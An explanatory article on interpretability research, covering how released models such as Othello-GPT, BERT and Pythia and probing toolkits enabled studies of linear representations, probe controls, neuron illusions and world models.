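# How Released Toy Models and Probing Toolkits Have Shaped Interpretability Research

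## What was released, and the ideas needed to follow the research

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain how a neural network arrives at its outputs by studying the numbers inside it. Much of this work uses networks that somebody else trained and put online. One example is Othello-GPT, which Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Kenneth Li released the weights (the learned numbers that define the network), the game data and the code. Neel Nanda re-analysed the model in about 20 hours and, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, gave a simpler account of how it keeps track of the board. Nanda thanks Li for the release and says the project would have been impossible without it.

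Because the first group released Othello-GPT's weights as well as a paper, Nanda could measure something they had not. Othello-GPT is a testbed, a small model or task released so that others can check claims about neural networks with few resources. Nanda argues that such models are useful because nobody knows in advance what training will produce in them, yet they are simple enough to analyze in detail. He also thinks they can very easily stop being relevant to the large language models that people want to understand.

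### What a transformer computes

Nearly all the models in this literature are transformers, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens. In a language model these are words or pieces of words; in Othello-GPT each token is a move, so there are 60 possible tokens, one for each square where a player can put a disc. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (512 in Othello-GPT), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. After the final layer, it converts the last token's vector into a score for every possible next token.

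*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this process in the terms that most later work relies on. Each token position has a running vector, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Suppose the stream held only two numbers. A token starts as (1, 0), one component adds (0, 2), another adds (−1, 1), and the stream now holds (0, 3). If a later layer reads that 3, a researcher can trace 2 of it to the first component and 1 to the second. Real transformers also rescale the vector before each layer reads it, which makes the contributions somewhat harder to separate, but still possible.

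Two kinds of component add to the stream. Attention heads move information between positions. A head assigns weights that sum to 1 to the current position and all earlier ones. It then adds the weighted average of what it reads from those positions to the current position's stream. If it gives a weight of 0.9 to a token carrying the value 10 and 0.1 to a token carrying 0, it adds 9. Elhage and colleagues showed that weighting the positions and copying information from them are separate operations, so researchers can study each on its own.

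MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on one position at a time. Each of their neurons takes a weighted sum of the stream and passes it through a nonlinear function, which in the simplest case replaces negative results with zero. For example, suppose a neuron computes x + y − 1 before the nonlinearity, where x and y are each 1 if some property is present and 0 if not. It outputs 1 only when both properties are present, so it detects a combination, which a plain weighted sum cannot do. The numbers that all these components compute for a particular input are the network's activations. They change with every input, unlike the weights, which stay fixed once training ends.

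### Features and probes

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. Researchers often take it to be a direction in activation space. Along the direction (0.6, 0.8), for example, the activation (3, 4) scores 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5, so the feature is strongly present, while (4, −3) scores 0. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks store concepts as directions. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list enough counterexamples that they treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation for some settings. A related hypothesis, superposition, is that networks store more features than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap. Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to try to separate the overlapping features. An SAE is a network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active entries of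 a large dictionary of directions.

The probe is the oldest method in common use for finding out whether a network represents a property. It is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict the property from the network's activations. For Othello-GPT, the probe takes the 512 numbers after some layer as input and predicts whether a given square is empty, black or white. A linear probe computes only one weighted sum of its inputs for each possible answer, while other probes have their own layer of neurons.

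Probe scores are hard to interpret. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, asks whether a score of 87.8 in an imagined experiment is high or low. In the Othello case, always guessing "empty" is right about half the time, and Li and colleagues found that a nonlinear probe on an untrained network was right about three-quarters of the time. Even random weights preserve some information about the moves. A powerful probe may also compute the property itself instead of finding it in the network. Nanda gives the extreme case of a probe that extracts the list of moves from the activations and computes the board from scratch. Negative results are also ambiguous. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that a linear probe that finds nothing shows only that the property is not linearly readable at that point in the network.

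### Why an intervention is stronger evidence

An accurate probe does not show whether the network uses the information the probe reads. Suppose a network stores the same fact twice, as a = 1 and b = 1, and computes its output as 2a. A probe can read the fact from b, but setting b to 0 leaves the output at 2, while setting a to 0 changes it to 0. This kind of test is called an intervention. It changes an activation while the network runs to see whether the output changes as an explanation predicts, and here it shows that the network uses only a. Li and colleagues intervened on the Othello model by altering its activations until their probe reported a different colour on one square. The model's predicted moves shifted towards those legal on the altered board. Another common form of intervention is patching, which in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023)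 means copying the outputs of earlier heads from the run on one text into the run on a minimally different text.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a chatbot refusing harmful requests to explain what probes and interventions can establish. If a probe predicts refusal from a layer's activations, this shows only that refusal can be decoded from that layer. The layer need not compute refusal, since an earlier layer could encode some other concept that drives both the activations and the refusal. If replacing the activations changes how often the model refuses, then intervening there affects refusal under the conditions tested. This doesn't show that it is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold against new kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get around the refusal). An intervention can also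 produce the expected output through the wrong mechanism, a failure that *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) tries to detect in GPT-2 and three larger models.

### Circuits

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that a researcher claims carries out one task. The best-known example came from the tiny attention-only transformers that Elhage and colleagues analyzed. When a text contains "Barack Obama" and later "Barack" again, a head in an early layer records, at each token, which token came before it. At the later "Barack", a second head uses this information to attend to "Obama", the token that followed "Barack" earlier, and raises its score as the next word. Elhage and colleagues named heads of the second kind "induction heads" and found them only in models with at least two attention layers. This fits the explanation, because the second head needs the output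 of a head in an earlier layer.

Researchers usually test a circuit by measuring its faithfulness, which is how much of the full model's behaviour on the task the circuit reproduces when the rest of the network is disabled. If the full model scores the right answer 4 points above the wrong one, and the circuit alone scores it 3 points above, faithfulness is 75%. Other circuits could do equally well even when faithfulness is high, so Joshi and colleagues treat circuit evidence as showing an effect on the prompts tested, not a unique location for the behaviour.

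### What people have released

The releases differ in how much of the research process they open up.

| Kind of release | What is public | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained on games, such as Othello-GPT | Weights, game records, code | Compare the activations with the true board after every move |
| Networks trained on arithmetic | Code, and data that anyone can generate; sometimes weights | Test every possible input; train many copies |
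| Small language models, such as GPT-2 small and the TinyStories models | Weights; training text for TinyStories but not for GPT-2 | Run and edit the exact network on new prompts |
| Model families with checkpoints, such as Pythia | Weights at many sizes, copies saved partway through training, training data, extra seeds for some sizes | See when a mechanism forms, and whether it recurs |
| Trained SAEs | The learned dictionaries | Look up and alter features without training a dictionary |
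| Software, such as TransformerLens | Code | Read or change any activation in a few lines |

GPT-2 small is a 124-million-parameter model from OpenAI. The TinyStories models were trained on simple synthetic children's stories, and Pythia comes from the non-profit EleutherAI. A seed is the random starting point of a training run. The arithmetic networks offer the most controlled setting. Addition modulo 113 (where the count returns to 0 after 112) has only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible input pairs, so a researcher can check a claim about such a network on all of them.

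Having the weights matters most when the original inputs could not separate two explanations. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a neuron in a translation model trained on toy data in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. That data cannot show whether the neuron responds to profession or gender. Anyone with the model can test this by giving it a sentence about a man with another job.

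Public code can also expose discrepancies that a reader of the report alone could not find. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) tests an automated evaluator that runs the code behind interpretability studies instead of only reading the write-up. When the evaluator checked an AI agent's study of how a model predicts acronyms, it found a circuit that overlapped with the reported one, but the score meant to measure the circuit's quality was 0.72, compared with 0.66 in the report. This modest gap appeared in all three evaluation runs.

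Researchers also combine these releases. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a study of how models represent whether an answer is correct, covers eleven public models ranging in size from GPT-2 small to 14 billion parameters. For GPT-2, it uses ready-made SAEs from Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE features, and loads them through the SAELens software library. Each SAE has 24,576 features.

### Four ways to re-examine a finding

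Once the materials are public, other people can run a new analysis on the same weights, retrain the model from scratch, repeat the study on other seeds or models, or compare the result with a baseline. A finding can pass one of these tests and fail another.

Nanda's weekend project and the fuller study that followed, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023), were both new analyses of the original paper's weights. Wattenberg had also worked on that paper. Because the network was identical, any difference between the accounts has to come from the analysis and not from training, but re-analysis cannot show whether the finding is a quirk of that one network. Analyses of the same network can also disagree. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports a "flip rate" of 0.73 for circuit findings when the analyst makes other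 defensible choices. Fixing the metric, the most influential choice, removes only 0.14 of that. Hardware can matter as well. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, running the same code on a different graphics processor changed several scores for GPT-2 by up to 0.21, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Retraining from scratch shows whether the published training procedure produces the result again. If it doesn't, either the paper left out a detail or the result was fragile, and it may take more runs to tell which. Retraining also lets a researcher change one part of the procedure and observe the effect. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026), a position paper on the study of training, describes an experiment on language models that suddenly develop an internal representation of syntax. The researchers changed when this happened and confirmed that it causes a later jump in grammatical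 ability. Analysing a finished model could not have established this. In another study the paper cites, researchers trained hundreds of small models to link attention patterns to behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. Most groups could not train that many large models.

Repeating an experiment on other seeds or models tests how widely a claim holds, which often depends on how specific the claim is. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) studied how Pythia-14M, a 14-million-parameter model, works out which sense of an ambiguous word is meant. The ability developed in much the same way across seeds, but the attention heads most responsible for it were in different layers, even though the models shared an architecture, a training recipe and a sequence of training tokens. A claim about how the ability develops would therefore hold across these seeds, but a more specific claim that named the heads' layer would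 not. The study then repeated its analyses on Pythia-410M, a model roughly thirty times larger. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* used a wider range, training seven different language models on Othello.

A baseline is a simpler method, or a deliberately random one, that a result must beat to count as evidence. The comparison can show that an impressive number would have turned up anyway, as with the probe on the untrained Othello network. But random baselines vary, so a single one can mislead. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) compared the effect of disabling chosen attention heads with that of disabling the same number of random ones. On Pythia 1B, a single random selection gave a score of 36%, against 4% for the intact model, which would suggest that disabling almost any heads has a large effect. Eight further random selections averaged 8% and ranged from under 1% to 28%. On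 OLMo 1B, another public model of about that size, the first random selection was typical, scoring 0.9% against an average of 1.1%.

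## Probing kits for BERT and the controls they lacked

According to *Mechanistic?*, a history of the field by Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), researchers were publishing focused studies of how neural networks represent grammar as early as 2016. The subject had its own workshop, BlackboxNLP, by 2018 and its own track at the main computational linguistics conference by 2020. Many of these studies used probes, which take little compute to train on a network that someone else has already trained. Preparing labelled data still took work, and the first public kits provided that data ready-made.

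### What the kits contained

Conneau and Kiela (2018) built *SentEval* to standardize how researchers test sentence encoders, which are networks that turn a sentence into a single vector. Groups that built these encoders had each used their own data preparation and classifier settings, so their results were not fully comparable. With SentEval, a user had to write only one function, which took a batch of sentences and returned their vectors. The toolkit downloaded the datasets and trained the classifiers with standard settings. Its first tasks were practical, such as judging whether a film review was positive, and a good score on them does not show which properties of the sentence the vector holds.

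*What you can cram into a single vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) introduced ten probing tasks, each with 100,000 training sentences from novels. The simplest were to predict a sentence's length or which of 1,000 words it contained. Others were to detect whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, or to predict the depth of the parse tree or the tense of the main verb. One of the hardest was to spot sentences in which an odd word replaced the original, such as "spoonful" where the novel had "ploy".

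*What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) introduced edge probing, which moved probing from whole sentences to words and phrases. It put eight labelling tasks into one format, in which the probe receives the vectors for one or two stretches of text and predicts a label. For example, given the vectors for "pushed" and "Mary" from "Mary pushed John", it should label Mary as the one who pushes. The probe doesn't receive the vectors for the rest of the sentence, so any information it gets about the context must have come through the network.

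John Hewitt and Christopher Manning's structural probe, also from 2019, tested for whole syntax trees. It learns a linear transformation of the word vectors that makes the squared distance between two transformed vectors match the number of links between the two words in the tree. In "The cat sleeps", "the" attaches to "cat" and "cat" attaches to "sleeps", so the target is 1 for each neighbouring pair and 2 for "the" and "sleeps". A probe this simple has little capacity to compute the syntax on its own.

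### Why so much of the work was on BERT

Tenney and colleagues tested four networks, which they chose because the weights and code were public and other researchers were likely to use them. The best was BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018. Google trained it mainly to fill in words hidden from a text, so its attention heads can attend to later words as well as earlier ones. The larger version, with 24 layers, scored an average of 2.7 points out of 100 higher than ELMo, an older recurrent network that processes a sentence one word at a time.

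Few groups could have trained their own BERT. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky et al., 2021) reports that one training run of the smaller, 12-layer version took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's specialised chips. The trained weights were free to download, and everyone who used them could compare results directly. By 2021, thousands of papers had reported on some aspect of BERT's performance. *CxGBERT* (2020) uses the name "BERTology" for research on how BERT works and what it captures.

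*BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) reported the best-known finding of this period. Older language software often handled a text in stages: parts of speech, then parsing, then names, then who did what to whom, then which phrases refer to the same thing. Using the edge-probing tasks, Tenney, Das and Pavlick found that, on average, the layers of BERT most responsible for each stage came in the same order. For individual sentences, though, the network could revise an early decision using information from a later stage.

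### Scores that untrained networks could match

A probe can score highly for reasons other than what the network learned. Conneau and colleagues tested encoders with random weights alongside trained ones. Probes identified which of 1,000 words a sentence contained with 88.8% accuracy using one random encoder, but only 58.3% using the same architecture trained to translate English into French. At detecting whether a word had been replaced with an odd one, the accuracies were 73.3% and 73.2%. The random encoder started from pretrained word vectors, and its random weights evidently preserved much of the information in them. Training did help on other tasks. For example, it raised accuracy at classifying a sentence's subject as singular or plural from 85.8% to 90.3%.

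The data also contained shortcuts. A probe on averaged word vectors, which ignore word order, identified the main verb's tense with 89.1% accuracy. In 95% of the test sentences, that tense was also the most common one in the sentence, so a probe could usually get it right without finding the main verb. An encoder trained to produce parse trees scored above the estimated human ceiling on several tasks. The same parser had produced both the encoder's training data and the probing labels, so Conneau and colleagues concluded that the encoder had learned to copy the parser's mistakes.

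The early kits did have some baselines. Edge probing, for example, included a version of ELMo with random weights above the word level. This baseline tests the network, but it doesn't show how much of the result comes from the probe itself.

### Control tasks and selectivity

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) addressed the problem of a probe that learns the task by itself. They gave the same probe a second task unrelated to language.

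For part-of-speech tagging, which has 45 possible tags, the procedure is as follows:

1. Draw a random tag for each distinct word in the vocabulary, with common tags drawn more often.
2. Give every occurrence of a word its random tag, whatever the context. If "dog" draws "adverb", it is an adverb everywhere.
3. Train the same kind of probe on the same activations to predict these tags, and test it on new sentences.
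4. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real tags. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

The random tags follow no linguistic rule, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. A probe that does this well could have done the same with the real tags. Hewitt and Liang ran the test on the first layer of ELMo, not on BERT:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
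|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same, with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 neurons | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The four probes have nearly the same accuracy on the real tags, but the one with 1,000 neurons could memorise arbitrary tags almost as well as it learned real ones. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, was the most popular way to constrain a probe, but it made no real difference here. Shrinking the hidden layer worked much better. On a syntax task that required finding the word each word attaches to, a probe with one hidden layer scored 93.0% on the random version and 92.3% on the real one.

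Measuring selectivity could also change conclusions about what a network had learned. With the 1,000-neuron probe, ELMo's second layer scored 97.0% on the real tags and an untrained network scored 97.1%. Accuracy alone would suggest that ELMo's layer had learned nothing about parts of speech, but its selectivity was 8.8, compared with only 1.6 for the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang's explanation is that word identity is easier to read from the untrained network, so the probe can use it there, whereas on the trained layer the probe must use something the network has learned.

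*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real text, but a control task always gives it the same tag, so the ideal model for the task would only memorise. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that prompts the language model instead of attaching a separate classifier. The method scored 74.5% on random tags, which made it the least selective probe by Hewitt and Liang's measure, but another test in the same study had ranked it the most selective. The study therefore questions the assumption that success on random tags must come from the probe alone.

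Hewitt and Liang's own figures support that doubt. The same linear probe scored about 76% on random tags with the untrained network, 71% with ELMo's first layer and 65% with its second. The differences must therefore come from how easily the probe could recognise words in each set of activations. Selectivity is still a useful warning about an overpowered probe, but it also depends on the activations being probed. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly the labels can be transmitted to someone who already has the activations. A probe that needs many examples or a complicated rule gets a worse score, even if it ends up accurate. The study built on Hewitt and Liang's released code and found that its measure did not require the same tuning of the probe.

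### A neuron with three meanings

Other researchers interpreted neurons without a probe, by collecting the sentences that activate a neuron most strongly and looking for what they share. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) did this for neuron 221 in BERT's final layer, using three datasets. The top sentences from Quora questions asked about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date, and those from a collection of novels had people pulling documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of briefcases and pockets. The model's weights were the same for all three datasets, and each pattern would have seemed a convincing explanation of the neuron to someone who saw only that list.

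To find out how common this was, the team had annotators look at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and in 14% of the random sets, so they were not simply imagining patterns. But they also found one in 82% of the sets for random directions in activation space, which nobody would expect to represent anything in particular. Across four datasets, a neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns.

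Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to two features of BERT's activation space. Each dataset occupies its own region, and similar sentences lie close together within a region. The sentences furthest along almost any direction therefore tend to come from a few tight clusters and resemble each other, but the clusters differ from one dataset to the next. The annotators also contributed to the illusion, because they varied a lot in how readily they saw patterns.

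Some directions do seem to carry a consistent meaning. The team also checked whether particular words became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. Within any single dataset, 23% to 30% of word–neuron pairs showed this pattern, compared with under 2% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed it in all four datasets, though that is still far more than chance would produce in all four. Because researchers cannot tell from a single dataset which directions have a consistent meaning, the team advised testing every interpretation on several.

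### Twenty-five copies of BERT

Using more datasets does not help if the network itself is unusual. Nearly everyone who studied BERT used the same few sets of weights, and Sellam and colleagues at Google pointed out that this makes it hard to separate the properties of one trained model from those of the training procedure. They trained the 12-layer BERT 25 times, changing only the initial weights and the order of the training data, and released all 25 models, along with 28 intermediate checkpoints from each of five runs.

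Models from different seeds varied most in behaviour that standard tests do not cover. When judging whether one sentence follows from another, they agreed on about 90% of ordinary test examples. On examples built so that an obvious shortcut gives the wrong answer, agreement fell to 82%, and accuracy varied by nearly 20 percentage points between seeds.

The main case study was on gender bias. The models had to work out whom a pronoun refers to in sentences about 60 occupations, and the bias score measured how closely their choices tracked the real gender balance of each job. Accuracy varied little across seeds (62.6% ± 1.2 points), but the bias score ranged from 0.1 to 0.7, so a researcher with only one copy of BERT could have reported either a small problem or a severe one.

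The release included a statistical method, the Multi-Bootstrap, for drawing conclusions despite this. It repeatedly draws random samples of both seeds and test examples, recomputes the average result each time, and uses the spread as the measure of uncertainty. Sellam and colleagues used it to show that extra training on text with the gendered pronouns swapped reduced the bias score by 0.16 on average. Training on such text from the beginning seemed to reduce it further, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.13). If they had sampled only the seeds and treated the 60 occupations as fixed, the same difference would have looked statistically significant (p = 0.005).

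The original BERT was something of an outlier. It beat all 25 new models at recognising duplicate questions but did worse than them at answering questions about a passage, and the team could not match all its scores with one set of training choices. They did not have its exact training data, so chance may not be the only reason for these differences. They also compared only the models' behaviour, not their internals. *All Roads Lead to Rome?* (2023) hypothesised that a one-to-one mapping links the activations of BERTs trained from different seeds. But if such a mapping can be complicated, two networks could hold the same information even though neuron 221 in one has no counterpart in the other.

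### Which lessons lasted

Control tasks are still in use. Barez and colleagues teach selectivity in their 2026 survey, although their summary describes the control only as random labels for inputs and omits the rule that each word keeps the same label wherever it appears. Without that rule, a probe could memorise nothing that would help on new sentences, so even a very powerful probe would look selective.

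*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea more carefully. Its probes predict which activations from a model's written-out reasoning will recover the answer when patched into another run. Activations from earlier positions in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore gives all activations at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, all 50 main probes beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other.

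*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) and *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) both cite the BERT illusion paper. The second extends the concern to interventions, where changing the activation along a chosen direction can produce the predicted output by activating a pathway that the model does not normally use. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that this definition of an illusion would also rule out good explanations, and that the examples found in practice result from how that paper trained and evaluated its interventions.

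Researchers also had to relearn other lessons. Many people who took up language model interpretability after 2021 came from computer vision or AI safety, and Saphra and Wiegreffe note that popular introductions to the field often start their reading lists in 2021 or 2022, after most of the work described here. They count the need for causal tests among the old arguments that people repeated, this time about SAEs. Researchers had been using interventions to check what probes found since at least 2018. They also returned to untrained networks as a control, using randomly initialised transformers as a baseline for SAEs.

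## Othello and chess models, and the question of whether they track the board

Researchers who probed BERT took many of their labels from parsers, which made mistakes. In a board game, by contrast, a short program can compute the correct position after any list of moves. Li and colleagues chose Othello because it has simpler rules than chess but still far too many possible games for a network to memorise.

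In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves therefore shows which squares are occupied, but the colour of each disc also depends on the moves made after it was placed.

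### A network trained only on lists of moves

Othello-GPT has eight layers with eight attention heads each, and about 25 million parameters. Its training data contained only lists of moves, with no information about the board or the rules, not even that C4 is next to B4. Li and colleagues trained one version on 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves. For a second version, they collected about 140,000 human games, including championship games, and kept a fifth for testing.

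In random games all legal moves are equally likely, so the best possible prediction gives each legal move the same probability and every illegal move zero. The synthetic model came close to this. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship model and 93.29% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another model without any games that opened with C4, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate was still 0.02% on games it had never seen.

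### The first probes and edits

The best linear probe on the synthetic model got 20.4% of squares wrong, not much better than the 26.7% on an untrained network. A probe with one hidden layer got only 1.7% wrong, but it did hardly better than the linear probe on the untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board, but not in a simple linear form.

Their intervention used the nonlinear probe and went as follows:

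1. Run the model on a partial game and read the board from its activations at the last move.
2. Choose one square and change its state, for example from white to black. This gives the target board.
3. Replace the activation x with x − α ∂L/∂x, where L is the probe's error measured against the target board and α is a small step size. The probe stays fixed while the 512 numbers in x change. Repeat until the probe reports the target board.
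4. Run the next layer and edit again. This is necessary because attention brings in information from earlier moves, which partly restores the old colour.

Li and colleagues compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the edited board in 1,000 test cases. The edit reduced the average number of errors per case from 2.23 to 0.22. In another 1,000 cases, the target was a position that no legal game can reach, and errors fell from 1.76 to 0.18. The model could not have memorised a game that led to such a position, so these cases are better evidence that its predictions depend on something like a board. The same procedure with linear probes gave worse results than making no edit.

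### "Mine" and "theirs"

Nanda found this result impressive but suspected the tools were too powerful. Gradient descent can push activations far from any that occur in normal use, and the nonlinear probe might have been computing the colours from simpler features. He looked at individual neurons in the released model and noticed that some were active on every other move. One neuron in layer 5 (the sixth layer, since numbering starts at 0) responded to white on D1 and black on E2 on odd-numbered moves, and to the opposite colours on even-numbered moves.

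This makes sense if the model records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. The model predicts moves for both sides, and the legal moves stay the same if you swap the colour of every disc and the player to move. "Mine" and "theirs" are therefore more useful categories than black and white.

To see why a linear probe fails here, suppose the network stores a number m for square F5, which is +1 if the disc there belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's.

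| Player to move | Disc on F5 | m | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | +1 | +1 |
| White | Black | −1 | −1 |
| Black | White | −1 | +1 |
| White | White | +1 | −1 |

Black and white discs each alternate between m = +1 and m = −1 from turn to turn, so no threshold on m can tell them apart. Giving a linear probe t as well doesn't help. Its score would be wm + vt + b, which would have to be positive in both rows with a black disc and negative in both rows with a white disc. The two scores for each color add up to 2b, so b would have to be both positive and negative, which is impossible.

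A probe with two hidden neurons can solve the problem. One neuron computes m + t, the other computes −m − t, and each replaces negative results with zero. Their sum is 2 for a black disc and 0 for a white one. Nanda speculated that the original nonlinear probe had learned something similar, in which case the probe, not the model, was working out the absolute colours.

The example also explains the linear probe's mediocre score. About half the squares are empty, and it is easy to tell which ones from the list of moves, so a probe that found every empty square but guessed the colour of every disc would be right about 75% of the time.

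Once the direction for "mine" is known, one subtraction can change a disc's owner in the network's representation. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, (1.4, 0.2), and the network stores ownership as a value m along the direction (0.6, 0.8), with 1 for "mine" and −1 for the opponent's. Then m = 1.4 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 1. Subtracting twice the direction gives (0.2, −1.4), which changes m to −1. A second feature along the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6) has the value 1 both before and after the edit.

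Nanda tried this on the real model by reversing the sign of one coordinate after layer 4, and the predicted moves changed to fit the new board. He considered this experiment the weakest part of his work because the edit needed some tuning and he had looked only at individual cases.

Before Nanda's result, Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, had discussed the original paper with Martin Wattenberg, one of its authors. Olah predicted that the probe was doing computation on top of a linear representation, while Wattenberg thought the representation was truly nonlinear. A prediction made in advance is better evidence for the linear representation hypothesis than an explanation after the fact, but this was only one prediction about one small model.

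### The systematic follow-up

Nanda and colleagues replaced the case studies with a benchmark. Their best linear probe for black, white and empty was 75.0% accurate. With the labels changed to "mine", "yours" and "empty", the same kind of probe reached 99.6%, slightly above the 98.7% of the best nonlinear probe for colours. In 1,000 test cases they added a single vector at each layer to change a disc's owner, which left an average of 0.10 errors. The gradient method left 0.12 and no edit 2.72. (Their way of counting errors differed slightly from that of Li and colleagues, so the figures in the two papers do not match exactly.)

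A linear representation also made it easier to trace where the information comes from. Attention heads in the first layer copy each earlier move to the current position, and their output points almost directly away from the probe's "empty" direction. After this step alone, a probe could classify squares as empty or occupied with 98.9% accuracy. Other heads attend only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's.

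The model also represents which discs the latest move flipped. Removing that signal for one disc shifted the predictions towards moves that would be legal if the disc had not flipped, and reduced errors from 1.69 to 0.49.

From about move 30 onwards, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer of the network than the complete board, and this became more common as the game went on. This does not fit the simple account in which the network first works out the board and then uses it to find legal moves. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may be enough late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. Board edits still worked in late positions, so the network seems to use the board alongside some other method.

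### What people mean by a world model

After these studies, the remaining disagreement was mostly about what it shows that the board can be read from a model's activations. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) uses "world model" for an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state of whatever produced the data. Othello-GPT meets this definition, since its activations determine the board. In reinforcement learning, the term usually refers to an explicit model of how the state changes after an action, and being able to read the board from the activations doesn't establish that Othello-GPT has one.

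Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, judge networks only by their behaviour. By their definition, a network has recovered the rules if the sequences it can produce are exactly the legal ones. A network could fail this test even if a probe can read the board from its activations, because it might not use the board consistently. It could also pass without storing anything that a linear probe can find.

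How the network works out the board is a further question. A person would update the position after every move. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer would need about as many layers as there are moves to do this, so one with eight layers cannot carry out up to 60 updates in a row.

### A bag of heuristics

One answer, from 2024, is that Othello-GPT learned a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of rules that each apply to a small part of the board and are usually but not always right. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes one of these rules. If someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, a neuron in layer 1 pushes the model's internal board towards "theirs" on B4, C4 and D4. The rule ignores who owns the discs, so it sometimes makes the wrong change, which later layers have to correct. Applying the same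 pattern elsewhere on the board requires other neurons.

Singh and colleagues automated the search for such neurons. For each one they trained a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move, to predict how active the neuron would be. With at most four questions in a row, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. A typical description is "C0 is empty, D1 is theirs and E2 is mine", which is a pattern that makes C0 a legal move. (This notation numbers the rows from 0.)

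They also tested whether these neurons behave as their trees predict. For each of the 60 playable squares, they chose two patterns that make a move there legal, such as a diagonal and a row, and switched off the neurons for the first pattern. The move's probability fell by 0.057 in positions with that pattern, compared with 0.031 in positions with only the other one.

The contrast was larger away from the centre, where the move lost at least 99% of its probability in 7.7% of positions with the targeted pattern, compared with 0.8% of the others. So the neurons have the specific effects the trees predict, but in most positions the move kept much of its probability without them. Singh and colleagues infer that the network has other ways of finding the same moves.

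A network can have an accurate internal board and still rely on a bag of heuristics, which are part of how it computes the board state that probes recover. Using heuristics instead of the exact rules matters mainly for reliability. A program that applies the rules of Othello handles unusual positions as well as common ones, but a network that adds up many heuristics may fail when an unusual combination of them gives the wrong result.

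### Do games that reach the same board get the same continuations?

Checking single moves can make a network look much better than it is. Vafa and colleagues imagine a version of Connect Four with seven columns, each 1,000 spaces high, in which the players just fill the grid. A program that picks columns at random keeps no record of the board, but its next move is legal in more than 99% of positions because columns are almost never full. Its failure to track the board shows up only in longer sequences of moves.

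Their first measure, compression, uses pairs of openings that lead to the same board, so every continuation that is legal after one is legal after the other. The test samples 30 complete continuations from the model after the first opening and checks whether the model also accepts them after the second, meaning that it gives each move a probability above 1%. The model fails for that pair if it rejects even one continuation.

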